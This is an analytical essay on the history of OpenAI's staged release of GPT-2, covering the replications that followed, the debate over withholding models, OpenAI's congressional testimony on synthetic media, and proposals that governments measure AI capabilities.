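In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy wrote that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project. He intended to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. Jack Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 spoke with him for about an hour, but by his own account he still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the long-term risks of AI. Leahy came to think that GPT-2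 itself mattered less than the precedent he would set by publishing. He believed that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

Accounts of this episode often leave out that Leahy's copy was poor. With OpenAI's help he measured its perplexity, a standard score for language models:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

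Here n is the number of tokens in the test, and the sum is the one that training tries to make as large as possible. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. Leahy published the comparison in *Addendum*:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
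| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the gap must have come from details of the training. Withholding the model therefore kept little or nothing dangerous from the public, although he thought someone could have used it as a starting point for a better one.

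The second attempt succeeded in August, when two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Neither had worked on language modelling before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted GROVER's public code and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit. They estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000. They released the model because they thought that many others could build one too, and because researchers needed such models to build detectors.

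The public had a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 from August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI's delay had kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months.

### Why one lab's restraint depends on the others

If several groups hold similar models, the public gets the technology as soon as the first of them publishes. With T₁ as the release date of the first group, T₂ as that of the second and so on:

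date of public access = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A lab that withholds a model cannot control when other groups publish comparable ones. Suppose that five other groups have such a model, and that each has a 5% chance of publishing it in any month, independently of the rest. The chance that all five hold back for six months is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Persuading one of them never to publish raises this to 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. These invented figures show why persuading one student not to publish could not secure the delay. If the groups disagree about the danger, the one that worries least will tend to publish first, even if most of the others are right to wait. Philosophers call this bias towards release the unilateralist's curse.

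Shevlane thinks academic AI research is badly suited to this kind of coordination. At one large conference in 2020, more than 1,000 papers came from nearly 500 organisations. Researchers build their careers on publishing, and nobody can make them delay it.

OpenAI also had trouble finding out how far the others had got. A lab can better decide how long to withhold a model if it knows whether its rivals are about to publish or are a year behind. But OpenAI explained in August that discussing progress with rivals meant "talking candidly about proprietary systems". It was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation, and there was no accepted procedure for discussing unreleased research. Others had trouble reaching OpenAI too. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to contact the researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions, without success, whereas OpenAI contacted Leahy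 almost immediately after he publicly announced a release date.

### Objections to the delay

According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. The critics had some grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, when academics could not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that this had led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while OpenAI had published only a short list of risks that nobody outside the company could check.

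Shevlane gives one reason such suspicion is hard to avoid. A lab that warns its model can do something new and dangerous is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, and academics already resented how much credit company labs received. One critic joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had improved the record on a Wikipedia test by 0.8 points of perplexity. The joke was a little unfair, since an average score of this kind is a poor measure of whether a model can keep a story going for a page, which GPT-2 did unusually well.

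The interviews with Shevlane offer a partial defence. Cameron said that staff had expected a hostile reaction, and they had begun to worry about the model months before announcing it. These recollections come from people with a stake in the matter. But OpenAI could hardly have changed other labs' habits without attracting attention, so it could have wanted publicity and still sincerely feared misuse. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

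A more substantial objection was that withholding models harms science. EFF pointed out that Google had released BERT in full and that much new research had followed. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep their work private, while the custom of open publication encouraged them to share it. If a respected lab broke with that custom, others would have an excuse to do the same. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software maker about a flaw and keeping quiet until the maker has fixed it. No company could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and in February OpenAI had given no date for publishing the rest. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult more widely, because it doubted that a single organisation could judge its own work objectively.

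OpenAI partly met these criticisms by publishing the output samples, taking on the four partners and eventually releasing everything. But it had only four partners, while 30-odd teams received GROVER, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued for withholding the model because fake media had never been so easy to make, at a time when people relied on social media more than ever. Leahy himself later helped found EleutherAI, a research group that released large models because it believed important safety research was impossible without them.

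The remaining objection was that the delay was futile because others could copy the model. For this reason, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, though it might set a precedent. OpenAI had claimed only that it could gain time, not that it could prevent copying. The value of the six months gained depends on how people used them. The partners produced some of the first evidence on credibility and misuse, but none of it led OpenAI to cancel a release, and they could have done much the same work after an immediate release. The time would have mattered more if they had found something alarming, because OpenAI could then have withheld the full model.

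Clark, who by 2024 was at Anthropic, a rival lab, reached a similar view in hindsight. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which he compared forecasting AI risks to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when.

### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's motives

OpenAI looked back on its handling of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, and that the only way to prepare for this was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It said it had treated GPT-2 this way. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and applying the lessons to later ones.

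Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the GPT-2 release. He accused the company of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of this had assumed AGI would come suddenly. He feared the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted caution, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

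The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified its caution by citing the misuse of text generators, and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. In May, it said the purpose of staged release was to evaluate the effects after each stage, which is close to its later definition of iterative deployment. However, OpenAI was right when it said in 2025 that practice for AGI had been part of the motive. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. But a lab can practice for AGI without expecting it to arrive suddenly. Cameron's reason for starting early was that progress was fast and getting faster. Brundage's account also slightly simplifies events, because OpenAI did not commit to further releases until May.

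Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defended the original caution in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that nobody in 2019 knew what the full model would do once it was public, and that the fears look silly only in hindsight. He also wrote that OpenAI had tested the danger while keeping the ability to turn the model off. But OpenAI could only withhold versions it had not yet released, because it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. It gained the ability to cut off access after release in June 2020, when it began to offer GPT-3 through an online service that ran on its own computers. OpenAI later reported that misuse of the service often took different forms from those it had feared most.

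### Comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

Seven people wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic also announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to everyone. It said that the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

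Sharing GPT-2 with chosen researchers was closer to responsible disclosure in the sense the EFF had insisted on. A software company that finds a flaw can repair it before attackers have the same tools, so even a short delay can reduce the harm. Cornell and Middlebury could measure the danger of GPT-2 but had no equivalent way to fix it.

Anthropic faced the familiar suspicion of hype, and outsiders examined its claims within a few months. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding such flaws.

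The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched one for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers used the model through Anthropic's service, so the company could tighten the safeguards or withdraw access after the launch.

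## Public advice: hearings and consultations

Jack Clark of OpenAI and Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, testified at four hearings of the House of Representatives between April 2018 and June 2019. Their testimony is the main public record of what OpenAI told the American government about the risks of AI in these years. Congress relied on what OpenAI's staff told it and, unlike OpenAI's four university partners, could not run the full GPT-2 in 2019.

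Public advice is information that a developer gives on the record, at an authority's invitation, without giving the authority access to the model. Anyone can later check what the developer said, and critics can respond, sometimes at the same hearing. But a hearing is a poor place to test a technical claim. In the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of one of the four hearings, each witness has five minutes to speak and each member has five minutes to question the whole panel.

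### Two hearings before GPT-2

Clark first testified on 18 April 2018, to the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology. This was the last of three hearings on AI that the subcommittee's chairman, Will Hurd, had planned. According to the committee's notice, *Game Changers* (2018), the hearing was meant to examine what government and the private sector could do about problems such as bias, privacy and global competition.

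In his written testimony, Clark's examples of misuse were pornographic films with celebrities' faces added and a demonstration at MIT that mapped Donald Trump's face onto Barack Obama's. He did not mention language models, and OpenAI did not present GPT until June. He thought traditional controls were poorly suited to AI, because it is software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers. Instead, he wanted developers to adopt ethical norms, such as looking at their own work as an attacker would and thinking carefully before releasing anything that others could easily turn to harm. He offered to help run a workshop in Washington where officials could tell researchers which misuses worried them.

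Clark told the subcommittee that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient", FedScoop reported. But he expected norms to come before legislation and later serve as "templates for law", and he hoped they would prevent "reactive regulation".

He also asked for more funded doctoral places, retraining for workers, regular measurement of AI's progress, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment. He suggested that every agency could run competitions to solve its own problems (Route Fifty, 2018). He supported his request for doctoral places partly with figures from Berkeley, which admitted 13 of 474 applicants in AI in 2011 and 46 of 2,229 by 2018. More places would also have given OpenAI more people to hire. Yet Clark warned the subcommittee against depending on witnesses like himself, and wrote that the best way to get a correct view of a subject was "learning about it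 yourself". That September Hurd and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Robin Kelly, published a 15-page white paper on AI and American policy, *Rise of the machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018).

Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee, chaired by Barbara Comstock and Randy Weber, heard Brockman on 26 June 2018. They wanted to understand the difference between "narrow" AI, which does a single task, and AGI. In the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Comstock opens by saying that AGI is decades away. Brockman replied that nobody could confidently rule out an earlier arrival. His main evidence was an OpenAI study of the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Growth of this kind follows a simple rule:

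growth factor = 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time, both in months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, computing power takes about 64 months to grow by the factor of 300,000 that Brockman gave. Under Moore's law, the older trend in computer hardware, it doubles about every 18 months and grows by a factor of only 12 over the same period. Brockman said he did not know whether this faster growth would be enough to produce AGI. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, answered that many experts were sceptical, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and even to define. Progress since then has been closer to what Brockman described.

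Brockman mentioned a language model once in his spoken testimony, when he said that a recent OpenAI system had "learned by reading 7,000 books". He did not name it, but the description fits GPT, which OpenAI had presented that month. He used it to show that AI was becoming less dependent on human-labelled data. He did not connect it with misuse, although his written testimony described fake images and videos of politicians.

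Debbie Lesko, a Republican from Arizona, then asked who was guarding AI research against espionage and hacking. Brockman said that researchers usually published their work and had only begun to discuss what might be too powerful to share. He said the decision was "right now kind of up to each company", and eight months later OpenAI made such a decision about GPT-2.

Brockman mainly asked governments to measure AI's progress and to lay the foundations for international coordination. He thought existing agencies could do the work. His written testimony warned that a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome less likely. But when Weber asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States "in a really bad spot", Brockman and the two other witnesses all said yes.

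### The Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes

By the time Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, OpenAI had announced GPT-2 and released its two smallest versions. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff (2019), recalled fearing in 2016 that Russia would mix forged documents with the ones it had stolen. He wanted social media companies to have policies against such deception before the 2020 election. A crudely altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just drawn millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours.

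Schiff played examples of a cloned voice, a video in which one person controlled another's head movements, and a face swap. He then showed four portraits and asked the room which were real, though none were. One of his three scenarios for 2020 and beyond was a troll farm that used "text-generating algorithms" to flood social media with false news, although he gave no example of synthetic text. The chairman had therefore raised one of OpenAI's main fears before Clark spoke. The House Intelligence Committee's official transcript (2019) lists Hurd among the members present, so at least one member had heard Clark before.

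Clark's written testimony presented GPT-2 as a product of ordinary research. OpenAI had taken a well-understood method, added some recently developed components and a large amount of public text, and studied what abilities emerged. The model's translations were very crude, and users could only lightly control what it wrote, but Clark expected the technology to improve. He also described staged release and the research partnerships and asked for support for this approach, writing that OpenAI was "seeking to evangelize" these practices among researchers and policymakers.

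To illustrate how GPT-2 worked, the testimony gave an example prompt, a sentence about OpenAI testifying in Washington that day. It did not include a continuation written by the model. Members could see the fake faces for themselves, but they had only Clark's description of the generated text, unless they or their staff looked up the samples and smaller models that OpenAI had published.

OpenAI had also checked how easily people could get deepfake tools. It found several that ran in a web browser, many more on the code-sharing site GitHub, and some paid services. Clark wrote that a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card was enough to develop synthetic media. This was a fair description of face-swapping, but not of training a language model as large as GPT-2. The two Brown students who replicated it that summer needed far more computing power.

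Clark told the committee that the problem would get worse and that few technical remedies would work on their own. The methods used to fake media were also useful in medicine, engineering and science, so it would be hard to restrict them without holding back valuable research. He thought it was often easier to control related systems than the technology itself. To stop telephone scams that used synthetic voices, for example, a government could make it harder for criminals to fake their phone numbers.

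Clark divided his remedies into technical, institutional and political ones. The table lists the main proposals and how useful each was likely to be against text like GPT-2's. He did not assess their usefulness against such text separately.

| Proposal | Who would act | Likely value against synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Study whether detectors can keep an advantage over generators | Researchers, with long-term public funding | Direct, though detectors in 2019 made too many errors to work alone |
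| Combine detectors with information about the account that posted the material | Social media platforms | Direct |
| Confirm that a recording came unaltered from a phone, and label other material as of unknown origin | Social media platforms | Small, since people can type or paste text |
| Keep a log of every edit to an image or video | Makers of editing software | None |
| Privately train and share large generators and detectors | Platforms and news organisations | Direct |
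| Hold competitions to build tools against fake media | Government | Depends on whether the competition includes text |
| Teach the public about AI | Government | Indirect |

Several of these proposals suited pictures and sound much better than writing. That was reasonable for a hearing about deepfakes, but Clark's testimony was less helpful for OpenAI's own language model than one might expect from its length. He also saw a risk in one of the labels, because if a platform announced that its software had identified a post as fake, forgers would learn which of their methods had failed.

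Clark's political remedies included a government effort to measure synthetic media and more money for DARPA's work on detecting it. He also wanted funding for studies of how other fields, such as gene editing and nuclear materials, anticipate misuse. He suspected that "large-scale regulation" would eventually be necessary, but for the moment he preferred to give the public better information, and he was wary of measures to ensure that what people say is true.

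Clark had also asked people in the AI community for their views, and had received 25 replies by the time he filed his testimony. They came from people in industry, academia and other professions, including journalism. Common themes were that fake media was as much a media problem as a technological one, that society needed ways to authenticate recordings, and that regulating basic AI research was not productive. Clark did not say how many people held each view or how many he had asked. Some respondents worked in an industry that new rules might bind, so the opposition to regulating research is weak evidence of what the wider field thought, and even weaker evidence that such regulation would be unproductive.

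Much of the discussion between members and witnesses was about social media companies. The Register's *AI is not the cause, it's an accelerant* describes exchanges about what platforms should do with videos like the one of Pelosi, which YouTube had removed and Facebook had left up. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thought removal was right. Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute wanted moderators to send fast-spreading posts to fact-checkers. The witnesses also discussed Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Clark said AI was "just an accelerant" of an old problem. The Register reports no questions about whether OpenAI should release the rest of GPT-2 or what any lab should do before publishing a model. AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) called the hearing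 a public warning about the software's power to deceive.

### The Science Committee's hearing on ethics

Clark testified again on 26 June 2019, this time to the full House Science Committee. Its chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, had called the hearing on the social and ethical implications of AI. She complained that the government's research plans treated ethics as an "add-on".

Clark did not mention GPT-2 in his spoken testimony. He talked about systems that recognised products from rich countries but not from poor ones, voice recognition that failed with heavy accents, and an image classifier that began misidentifying objects in a room after researchers added an elephant to the picture. He asked for better tests of AI systems, regular measurement by an agency such as NIST, and funding for research that brought computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.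 He said OpenAI had just hired its first social scientist.

Language models came up only when Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, discussed energy. She cited a study in which training one language-processing model produced as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Anthony Gonzalez, a Republican from Ohio, asked how federal agencies could ensure tools existed to detect deepfakes. Clark replied that Congress could have discussed deepfakes two years earlier if someone in government had been following the research.

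The other questions covered jobs, Chinese competition, trade secrets and surveillance of workers. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, compared humanity to the Neanderthals and asked how much AI research went into preventing "self-awareness and ambition". Clark said that OpenAI's safety team was working on ways for machines to learn human values. Sherman was not reassured and said he did not want to be "replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence".

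### Other consultations and commissions

Governments also sought advice from AI companies through at least five other channels, most of which had little opportunity to consider GPT-2.

In November 2018, the US Commerce Department asked the public which emerging technologies it should place under export controls. Its candidates in AI included natural language processing and the manipulation of audio and video. The consultation could have led to legal limits on sharing a model abroad, but comments closed in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The first AI control to follow, in January 2020, covered software for analysing geographical images.

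NIST drew on outside comments for its AI standards plan, which it published in August 2019, after OpenAI had announced GPT-2. The plan set priorities for standards across AI as a whole but made no rules for particular models.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, which included senior figures from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle but no one from OpenAI. Unlike witnesses at a hearing, the commissioners wrote the recommendations themselves.

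In Britain, DeepMind and Microsoft gave evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on AI, which ran from 2017 to April 2018, before the first GPT was released. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, brought together experts from governments, business, universities and civil society to draft principles for AI, which its member countries adopted in May 2019. The principles include safety and accountability but do not mention language models.

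### Whether developers set the agenda

Whittaker raised the main objection to this kind of advice at the hearing of 26 June. She testified that a few companies controlled AI and used secrecy laws to make independent testing nearly impossible, so much of what the public knew about AI was "written by the marketing departments" of those companies. A developer can influence Congress without lying, by choosing which dangers to describe. Legislators who know little else may then choose among the remedies it suggests.

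Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, added that companies could harm people who contradicted them. She had co-written a study in which an Amazon face-analysis product made no errors on white men but had a 31% error rate on women of colour. She testified that an Amazon vice president had then made false statements to discredit the research. She asked Congress to fund research free of conflicts of interest, and proposed a 0.5% tax on the revenue of six large technology companies, which she said would raise more than $4 billion. She also argued that people harmed by AI systems should count as experts and take part in governing those systems.

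The hearings partly support this objection. None of Clark and Brockman's requests described above would have placed a legal duty on an AI lab. They asked for measurement, research money, education and competitions, several of which would have helped OpenAI. Whittaker wanted Congress to require assessments of an AI system's effects before anyone used it, make companies waive trade-secret claims that prevented oversight, and strengthen whistleblower protections. Clark also mentioned such assessments favourably, but as something for government, industry and universities to develop together.

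OpenAI's figures also influenced how members talked about AI. At the 2018 hearing Bill Foster, a physicist and Democrat from Illinois, called the growth in computing power a "key observation". A year later Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, repeated the factor of 300,000 and the comparison with Moore's law. He described the increase as growth in "machine-learning power", although the study had measured how much computing developers used, not how capable their systems had become.

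Brockman came closest to promoting his own organisation in a written answer after the 2018 hearing. Comstock had asked whether government, industry or universities should conduct research on AGI. He replied, without mentioning government, that progress would probably need the intellectual environment of universities, the resources of industry and the experimental habits of a Silicon Valley start-up. He wrote that OpenAI had "deliberately structured" itself to balance resources and flexibility, but added that organisations with other structures could also serve the public interest.

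But the committees also had a large influence on the agenda. Clark talked about disinformation to the Intelligence Committee and about bias to the Science Committee two weeks later because those were the topics they had asked about. The Science Committee invited two of the industry's sharpest critics to sit beside him, and Beyer counted 24 concrete recommendations from the whole panel. Whittaker's remark about marketing also fits OpenAI less well than most companies, since OpenAI had publicised the dangers of its own model, although some critics considered that marketing too.

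OpenAI's witnesses accepted part of the objection. Clark told the Science Committee that the available data on AI came from industry, "which has its own biases", and that government should therefore collect data itself. Brockman had said in 2018 that decisions about ethics should not be "in the hands solely of people like me".

Congress had more reason to rely on developers for advice about GPT-2 than about synthetic media in general. In June 2019 only OpenAI and the partners it had chosen could test the full model, so Congress needed OpenAI to tell it what the model could do. On synthetic media, people other than developers also had the necessary knowledge. David Doermann, who testified beside Clark on 13 June, was a professor at the University at Buffalo and had previously managed DARPA's programme on detecting manipulated media. Outsiders could also test products that were on sale. Buolamwini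 had found serious faults in a product Amazon was selling, without the company's help.

It had less reason to defer to OpenAI about remedies. Knowing how a model works does not qualify someone to decide how platforms should handle political speech or who should pay for the harm. Clark had admitted to the Intelligence Committee that OpenAI did not know how to gather systematic evidence even about the danger itself.

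### What followed in law

Congress passed its first provisions on deepfakes in December 2019, as part of the annual defence bill. They required the director of national intelligence to report on foreign governments' ability to use manipulated media, including machine-generated text, and to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at American elections. They also authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology.

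The prizes resemble the competitions Clark had asked for in June, and the House Intelligence Committee helped write this part of the bill, but the similarity is not enough to show that OpenAI's advice led to them. DARPA had been funding research on detection since 2016, and the Pelosi video had given Congress a separate reason to act.

A December 2020 law directed NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of January 2021 coordinated federal research and directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. Jim Baird, the Science Committee's senior Republican at the June 2019 hearing, had said that the committee would work on a national AI strategy, so the witnesses at that hearing did not originate the plan for such a law.

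Proposals to revive the Office of Technology Assessment failed, though the Government Accountability Office expanded its work on science and technology in 2019. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, to which Buolamwini had suggested adding her tax, did not pass. None of the laws that passed required a lab to tell the government about a dangerous model or to let officials test one before its release.

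## The proposal that governments measure AI capabilities

Capability measurement was the policy idea OpenAI pressed most consistently in the late 2010s. It means systematically testing what AI systems can do, and repeating the tests over time to show how fast the systems are improving. OpenAI asked governments to do this at all four hearings and in the GPT-2 announcement.

### How OpenAI made the request

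Jack Clark first proposed to Congress in April 2018 that the government measure AI capabilities. He helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects statistics on AI, and had seen through that work how much information was missing. Clark told a congressional subcommittee that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, that robotics researchers had no standard settings in which to compare results, and that there was little information about how widely companies and governments used AI. He suggested that NIST take the main role in measuring AI for the government. He also pointed to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress before it closed.

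Two months later, at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Greg Brockman called measurement OpenAI's "primary recommendation" to policymakers, and he returned to it several times. When a member asked how universities and industry could work with government, he said they should start with measurement. When another asked how AI would affect jobs, he said nobody had enough information yet and that measurement would help. He wanted forecasts to replace intuition and thought countries should coordinate on measurement.

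In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI wrote that governments should consider efforts "to measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems", and to monitor how AI spread and affected society. It said better evidence would help both labs and governments decide what to publish. OpenAI stood to benefit from such evidence itself, because it had just withheld the model without knowing how dangerous it was.

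Clark made the case twice more in June 2019. He told the Science Committee that the country needed "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI. In the same testimony, he asked the government to continually test AI products on the market for harmful faults such as bias, using standard tests that NIST could develop. The weather comparison is only partly apt, because the most advanced AI models are usually inside companies, whereas forecasters can observe the atmosphere without anyone's permission.

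### The argument and its weak points

Clark's testimony to the Intelligence Committee contains the fullest version of the argument, which has four premises:

1. AI's capabilities advance faster than governments respond.
2. A government can respond quickly only to something it already knows about.
3. Knowing what AI systems can do requires shared tests, so that people can compare one system with another and this year with last year.
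4. Government is needed to bring together the people who could agree on such tests, and to keep the testing going.

If all four are true, governments should set up and pay for measurement before they need the results.

GPT-2 is good evidence that policy lags behind capability. OpenAI went from GPT to GPT-2 in eight months, and when it released the full model no agency yet had the job of testing language models. But ignorance is only one cause of delay:

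total delay = time to notice + time to agree + time to act

Measuring AI capabilities mainly helps governments notice developments sooner, not necessarily act on them sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress in 2023 and expected it to set basic rules for advanced AI. In a September 2026 Axios interview, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he said this had not happened, partly because "it appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things".

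A government can also sometimes respond quickly without knowing what a system can do. It needs that knowledge to restrict the system, but some defences work however good the technology is. Clark's own proposal to make phone numbers harder to fake would hinder scammers whether or not anyone had measured the quality of synthetic voices.

The case for shared tests was stronger. Clark asked how good AI systems were at producing synthetic media and how well software could recognise it, and answered, "we don't know!" Researchers had many ways of judging such systems but had not standardised them, and he did not expect that they would. OpenAI's own detection results show why this matters. A simple classifier's accuracy at detecting text from the full GPT-2 differed by 19 percentage points between two settings of the model, so a legislator who heard only one figure would have misunderstood the problem.

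The most doubtful premise is that only government could measure AI capabilities. Researchers had created the GLUE language tests without a government agency to organise the work, and Stanford already ran the AI Index. Clark claimed only that government had "a valuable role to play" in bringing people together. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) later gave a better reason for public involvement: think tanks and companies may drop a project after a few years, and private funders may choose measures that suit their commercial interests. This supports public funding and public control over what to measure, but officials need not run every test themselves.

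### What measuring synthetic text would have required in 2019

If NIST had set out to measure synthetic text when OpenAI announced GPT-2, it would have needed more than perplexity, the standard score for language models, which does not measure whether readers believe the text. OpenAI's fears pointed to three more useful measures: how many readers find the text credible, how often software detects it, and how much human work it still takes to produce a usable text.

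NIST would then have had to test every model with the same opening lines on the same subjects, at comparable settings, and without people selecting the best output. Readers would also have had to rate articles written by people. The Cornell researchers changed several of these conditions between their summer and autumn studies, so the two sets of results cannot be treated as a single trend. The choice of subjects would have mattered too, since GPT-2 wrote far better about Brexit than about technical matters.

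The number of readers depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. If a share p₁ of readers believes one model's text and a share p₂ believes another's, a standard approximation for the number needed per model is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study needs about 150 readers for each model to tell 60% from 75%, and about 1,250 to tell 70% from 75%. The autumn study had 200 readers per version, which, with yes-or-no answers, would have been enough to find a large improvement between versions but not a small one.

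Human work was closest to OpenAI's original warning, which was about cost. A simple measure is:

cost per usable text = (g + r) / q

Here g is the time it takes to generate a draft, r is the time a person takes to read it, and q is the share of drafts good enough to use. Suppose generation takes almost no time and reading takes two minutes. If half the drafts are usable, as OpenAI found on familiar subjects, each usable text takes four minutes. If only 3 in 20 are usable, the proportion the Cornell researchers picked in their first study, each takes about 13 minutes. An agency could compare these times with how long a person needs to write the same text, and repeat the test on each new model.

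Access to the models would have been harder to arrange than the statistics. From May 2019, NIST could have studied detection using the output samples OpenAI published from all four versions of GPT-2. But NIST would have needed an agreement with OpenAI, like the ones the four universities had, to run its own prompts on the largest version. To learn whether GPT-2 was typical, it would also have needed access to other developers' models, including Nvidia's larger one, and OpenAI or any of the others could have refused.

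Little of this required new science. Researchers at Cornell did a good part of it within months, with OpenAI's permission. But nobody had the job of repeating the same test on each later model.

### The 2021 design

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, by then at Anthropic, developed the request into a fuller plan. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as measuring continually to detect changes. They wanted governments to track both AI systems already in use and new capabilities emerging from research.

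Whittlestone and Clark's main example of testing systems in use was face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial products performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM changed its product in response. Their project had built on a dataset and a method from NIST. In 2019 NIST tested more than 100 face recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted results like these to be produced continuously, because companies keep updating their systems after an audit.

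To follow new capabilities, governments would count research papers by subject, track scores on well-known tests and watch the inputs to AI development, such as data, money and computing power. Computing power was especially informative about language models, because more of it tended to produce models with greater potential for both benefit and harm. Governments could also compare trends and, for example, put more money into defence if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving faster than tools for defending them.

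Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects that met an existing need in some part of government. The table lists five of them. Its last column applies the plan to GPT-2, which Whittlestone and Clark did not do themselves.

| Pilot project | What it could have told officials about GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hold competitions in areas that matter to policy | How well software detects synthetic text, if the organisers chose that task |
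| Track who controls talent, computing power and data | Which groups could soon build a similar model |
| Record concrete harms from AI | Very little, because OpenAI had found no serious misuse |
| Count the AI systems in use in each sector | Very little, because GPT-2 was mainly a research model |
| Study which people AI datasets represent | Possible sources of bias, if OpenAI had shared its training data |

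Tracking talent and computing power would have been the most useful of the five. OpenAI had trouble finding out how close other groups were to copying GPT-2, and an agency could have told it roughly how many were capable of doing so.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to set the aims and keep the main datasets and search tools, while universities and companies did some of the technical work. Doing much of the work in-house would give the public sector people who understood the technology and make the results more likely to fit the decisions officials had to make. The paper contains no budget, but the cheapest version would give more money to teams that already did similar work, and the most ambitious would create a new department. They thought the plan could easily fail if a government set up a measurement body with no connection to policymakers.

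The proposal also limited government testing to what any customer could buy. Whittlestone and Clark said they were not proposing privileged access to companies' internal work, though they did allow for companies privately sharing information about emerging security threats. Under that limit, an agency in February 2019 could have tested only the smallest GPT-2. It could have learned from OpenAI's paper that a stronger version existed, but it could not have checked OpenAI's description of it.

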